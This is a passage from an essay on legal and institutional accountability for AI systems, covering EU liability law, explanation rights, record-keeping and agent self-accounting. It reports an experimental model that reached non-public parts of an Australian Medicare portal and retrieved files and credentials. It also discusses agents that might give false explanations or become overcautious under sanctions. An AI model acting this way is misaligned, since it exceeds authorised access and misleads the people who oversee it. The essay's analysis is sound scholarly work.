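2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can require the maker to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
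3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. If the maker complies but the robot is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she can still succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes whatever she could not fully prove.
5. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

The maker can be liable even if nobody explains the robot's choice. But an explanation could help the maker rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the robot had checked whether the patient understood the risk. A maker whose own engineers can't explain the robot's choices may have no evidence to rebut it with. The Directive gives companies a financial reason to build systems they can explain, and moves some of the cost of opacity from patients to manufacturers.

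The court would still face a moral question. If the patient understood the risk and refused, a robot that respected her choice may have been as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though she ended up in hospital. To find the robot defective, the court would have to decide that a safe care robot calls the nurse in such a case, or at least asks what "not now" means.

A maker pays only if its product is defective, and careful makers should have fewer defects to pay for. Makers who object that it is unfair to charge a careful company as much as a careless one overlook this. Somebody also has to bear the loss, and the maker can insure against it and include it in the price more easily than a patient can pay for a hospital stay. Because the payment is compensation and not a punishment, it doesn't require proof that the maker did wrong.

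More troublingly, the Directive restores part of the responsibility gap. A maker can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. This resembles the case that worried Matthias most. However, member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions, and the care robot's maker should find it hard to use, since engineers already know that such systems can misread ambiguous refusals.

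The Directive also limits compensation to certain types of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. Discrimination alone is not a ground for compensation, so April, whom Herbert's system ranked low because of her race, would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

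### Duties to explain and keep records

April would first struggle to find out why the company rejected her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but lawyers disagreed for years about how much information that required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person affected is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed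 the result.

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful as well as clear. A sensible letter about April's lack of experience would fail this test if the decision had been based on her postcode. The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as an excuse. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

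The Court accepted a counterfactual, the kind of explanation that Baum and colleagues thought less useful to Herbert. But learning that another postcode would have changed the result might be what April needs for a discrimination claim. A counterfactual would be less useful to her if the company varied a harmless fact, such as her years of experience, and left the postcode out.

This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect someone significantly. If Herbert considers each application himself, his company can argue that April has no such right. That would be an odd result, because putting a human in charge would have made the decision harder to question. The Court limited this argument in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which treats a credit score as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking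 that Herbert almost always follows.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act suits April's situation better. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems, including recruitment systems, to make decisions about her. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, but only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

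Article 86 seems to have taken effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that amendments in force since 27 July had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties. A company could still argue that nobody can use Article 86 until the rules on high-risk systems apply, which for recruitment is in December 2027.

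The daughter would probably gain nothing from Article 86. It covers listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and bringing tablets to nursing home patients does not appear to be one of them. A robot that counts as a medical device may be high-risk under another part of the Act, but Article 86 does not cover that part. The right also belongs to the person the decision concerns, in this case her mother.

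Any right to an explanation depends on someone having kept the evidence. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. A good recorder would show, for example, that Robot B never assessed the patient's understanding.

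A recorder inside the robot cannot show why the home bought it or who decided that the nurse should cover two floors. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued for recording the whole process around a system. They drew on administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach decisions. They divided the process into commissioning, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. For the care robot, the records would include the manager's reasons for buying it, the data behind its first settings, the log of that evening, and whether anyone had examined earlier complaints.

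This requires less of the robot than a full explanation does, because a forum can judge much of the human conduct even if the robot's software stays opaque. It also fits Bovens's preference for judging each person by her own contribution. But a recorder at the bedside stores the words and movements of sick people all night, so the home has to limit who can see the recordings and how long it keeps them.

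Sceptics of such duties can point out that information changes nothing by itself. CK, for example, could win the right to an explanation and still have no phone contract. Cranefield and Oren's *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises a distinction by Jonathan Fox, who studied public institutions. The power to demand answers from an institution creates soft accountability, while hard accountability also requires the power to impose sanctions or compensate victims.

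But the records make other remedies possible. Under the GDPR, people can contest many of the automated decisions they are entitled to have explained, and a plaintiff in a product liability case can use the records as evidence. The organisation that keeps the records also controls what goes into them, so an outside body should decide the minimum contents. Otherwise the home might record the patient's words and leave out the nurse's workload.

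### Agents that give their own account

Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability relationships itself, with people or with other agents, rather than how companies should answer for their systems. They want such agents both to give accounts and to demand them.

The agent would go through much the same stages as the actor in Bovens's definition, from giving an account to facing a judgement. The judgement may require a remedy, such as correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible or making changes to prevent a repeat.

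*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, an earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, lists the abilities this would take. The agent must understand what others expect of it and keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer later questions. It must be able to debate its beliefs, plans, norms and values, and to change its own reasoning when the outcome of the debate requires it. If its actions affect people, it must also consider how important different human values are to them. HERA and the contrastive systems supply parts of the debate, but most of them rely on people to change the system afterwards.

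Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. One robot is carrying supplies to a disaster zone when it makes way for another that is rescuing casualties. The supply robot takes a longer route, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, when the condition of the wounded has worsened. The human operator asks why it took that route, then why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norm allows a survey only if the mission is above a certain priority and the map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map was only two hours old.

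The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes and sends a drone with the supplies. He also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. Several of them stop working a few days later, and his supervisor asks him to account for that. He had not consulted a maintenance technician, so the supervisor makes doing so compulsory.

A similar conversation on the ward could end with the manager telling the care robot to ask what "not now" means. The earthquake example also shows why a remedy must itself be checked. If the robot then asks every patient to explain what she means, it may wake many of them.

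The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the robot's answers are true. The supply robot follows explicit norms and can quote the one it used. If a language model stated a norm that had not guided its action, the operator would be changing a rule that the model does not follow. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda with an invented scenario, and they have not tested how well such conversations work with learned systems.

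Punishing the agent is also problematic, because it may encourage excessive caution and dishonesty. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. They acknowledge research showing that people who expect to answer for their actions can become too cautious, but think that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem. However, a care robot that loses points for every missed dose would have a good reason to call the nurse each time a patient hesitated. It would also have a reason to give whichever explanation attracted the smallest penalty, even if it was false.

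A fair defence of the proposal is that learning matters more here than sanctions. The robot's account can help people find a bad rule even if the robot has no stake in the outcome, just as an engineer can learn from a diagnostic test without blaming the machine. The proposal is strongest when people use the robot's account to improve the robot and expect someone else to pay or apologise.

Some people have wanted to go further and make the machine itself legally liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against the idea the same year in *Of, for, and by the People*, warning that people could use robots as a shield against liability, as they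 sometimes use companies without assets. The daughter might win her case against the robot and find that it owned nothing, while its maker kept the profits. Legal liability would then shift away from the maker, much as Lima and colleagues feared that explanations would shift blame.

Supporters can reply that companies are legal persons too, although they have no feelings, and that the law could require every robot to have insurance or a fund of its own. This would get the daughter her money, but the fund would have to come from the maker or the home, and the British rules for cars already make an insurer pay without treating the car as a person. A company also consists of people who can change what it does and who lose something when it fails. The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, saying that AI systems should not have legal personality.

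### The Medicare portal and the Sydney hearing

The four proposals can be tested on a case in which an agent acted without instructions and a parliament demanded an account. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

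Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the breach between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another government body. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during the review that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

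On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Bovens's definition fits this hearing quite well.

The *actor* was OpenAI, and Kwon spoke for it. Nobody called the agent as a witness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, so the company had some say in which person answered questions.

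The *forum* was the joint select committee on AI, which could question the company in public. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the committee as having 12 members from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents. But Services Australia, the prime minister, the police and the people the health system serves also had reasons to want an account, and each needed a different one.

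The *account* covered the agent's conduct and the company's. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had already admitted that its models had accessed government sites without authorisation. At the hearing, much of the reported questioning was about the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and now thought it better to give even partial information. KBC reports that he told the committee that staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and so had approached technical people. These are reasons for human decisions, and the committee could judge them without knowing how the model works internally.

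The account also changed on whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The email of 10 September, as Information Age quotes it, reported no evidence of this. The later statement, as IT-Online relays it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, and both the email and the statement reported no sign that the model had accessed patients' records. Still, a security team that relied on the email might have left a stolen password in use.

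The *consequences* were mostly informal. OpenAI apologised, received much bad publicity and changed its procedures. According to KBC, Kwon said that the company now monitored models in real time during tests and had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and not opened an investigation. Bovens counts bad publicity as a sanction, so the hearing was more than a public relations exercise, although the forum depended heavily on the company's cooperation.

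With advance acceptance, a senior executive would have agreed before the test to answer for it, and the committee could have asked for that person. OpenAI wrote in its statement that it intended "to take accountability", partly by helping to develop ways of disclosing such incidents. This is a promise about future work, made after the harm and on the company's own terms. A useful advance promise would have named a person and the forums she had to answer to, including foreign ones, since the agent also acted outside the United States. It would also have included a duty to notify those forums of any incident.

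Liability without fault would have achieved almost nothing, even if the EU's Directive had applied in Australia. The Directive compensates natural persons, but the most obvious loss fell on a government agency. It also does not cover the known harm, which was unauthorised access and the cost of dealing with it. Finally, OpenAI was still testing the model and had never placed it on the market, and a law about defective products does not fit harm caused at that stage.

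Australia's government is considering a proposal closer to the case. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, and Information Age reports that one option, so far only a suggestion, is an offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop that. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone directed or foresaw the particular act, but unlike a plaintiff under the Directive, they would have to show a failure of care. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would make ignorance a weaker excuse than it is in Matthias's argument, because a reasonable developer would have found out what its system could do.

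Records did more than any other measure to bring the breach to light. OpenAI could reconstruct it two months later because it had kept data from its training and evaluation runs. Its review covered billions of these runs, and Information Age reports that the wider review involved about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. For almost a month after documenting the breach, the company alone decided whether anyone outside would see the evidence. A right to an explanation would not have changed that, because people cannot ask for an explanation of something they have not heard about. The rights in the GDPR and Article 86 also apply only to decisions about individuals, and the agent had not made one.

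An agent able to give its own account might have changed the outcome earlier. Before going into the portal, it could have reported that the published statistics did not answer the question and asked whether to stop, provided that someone at OpenAI was there to answer. Afterwards, it could have told the security team what it had done and which of its norms had allowed it. In Cranefield and Oren's proposal, the process begins when someone notices a failure, as the operator does in their earthquake example. In June nobody noticed, so an accountable agent would also have to report its own trespass without being asked.

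The most obvious omission from all four proposals is therefore a duty to tell the injured party promptly. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. The review recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting such incidents, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting rule and sets no start date. The government expects to put national standards to parliament in 2027. Under these standards, it plans a dedicated regulator with the power to penalise companies that do not notify the regulator rapidly, though someone in the agency would still have to read the notification.
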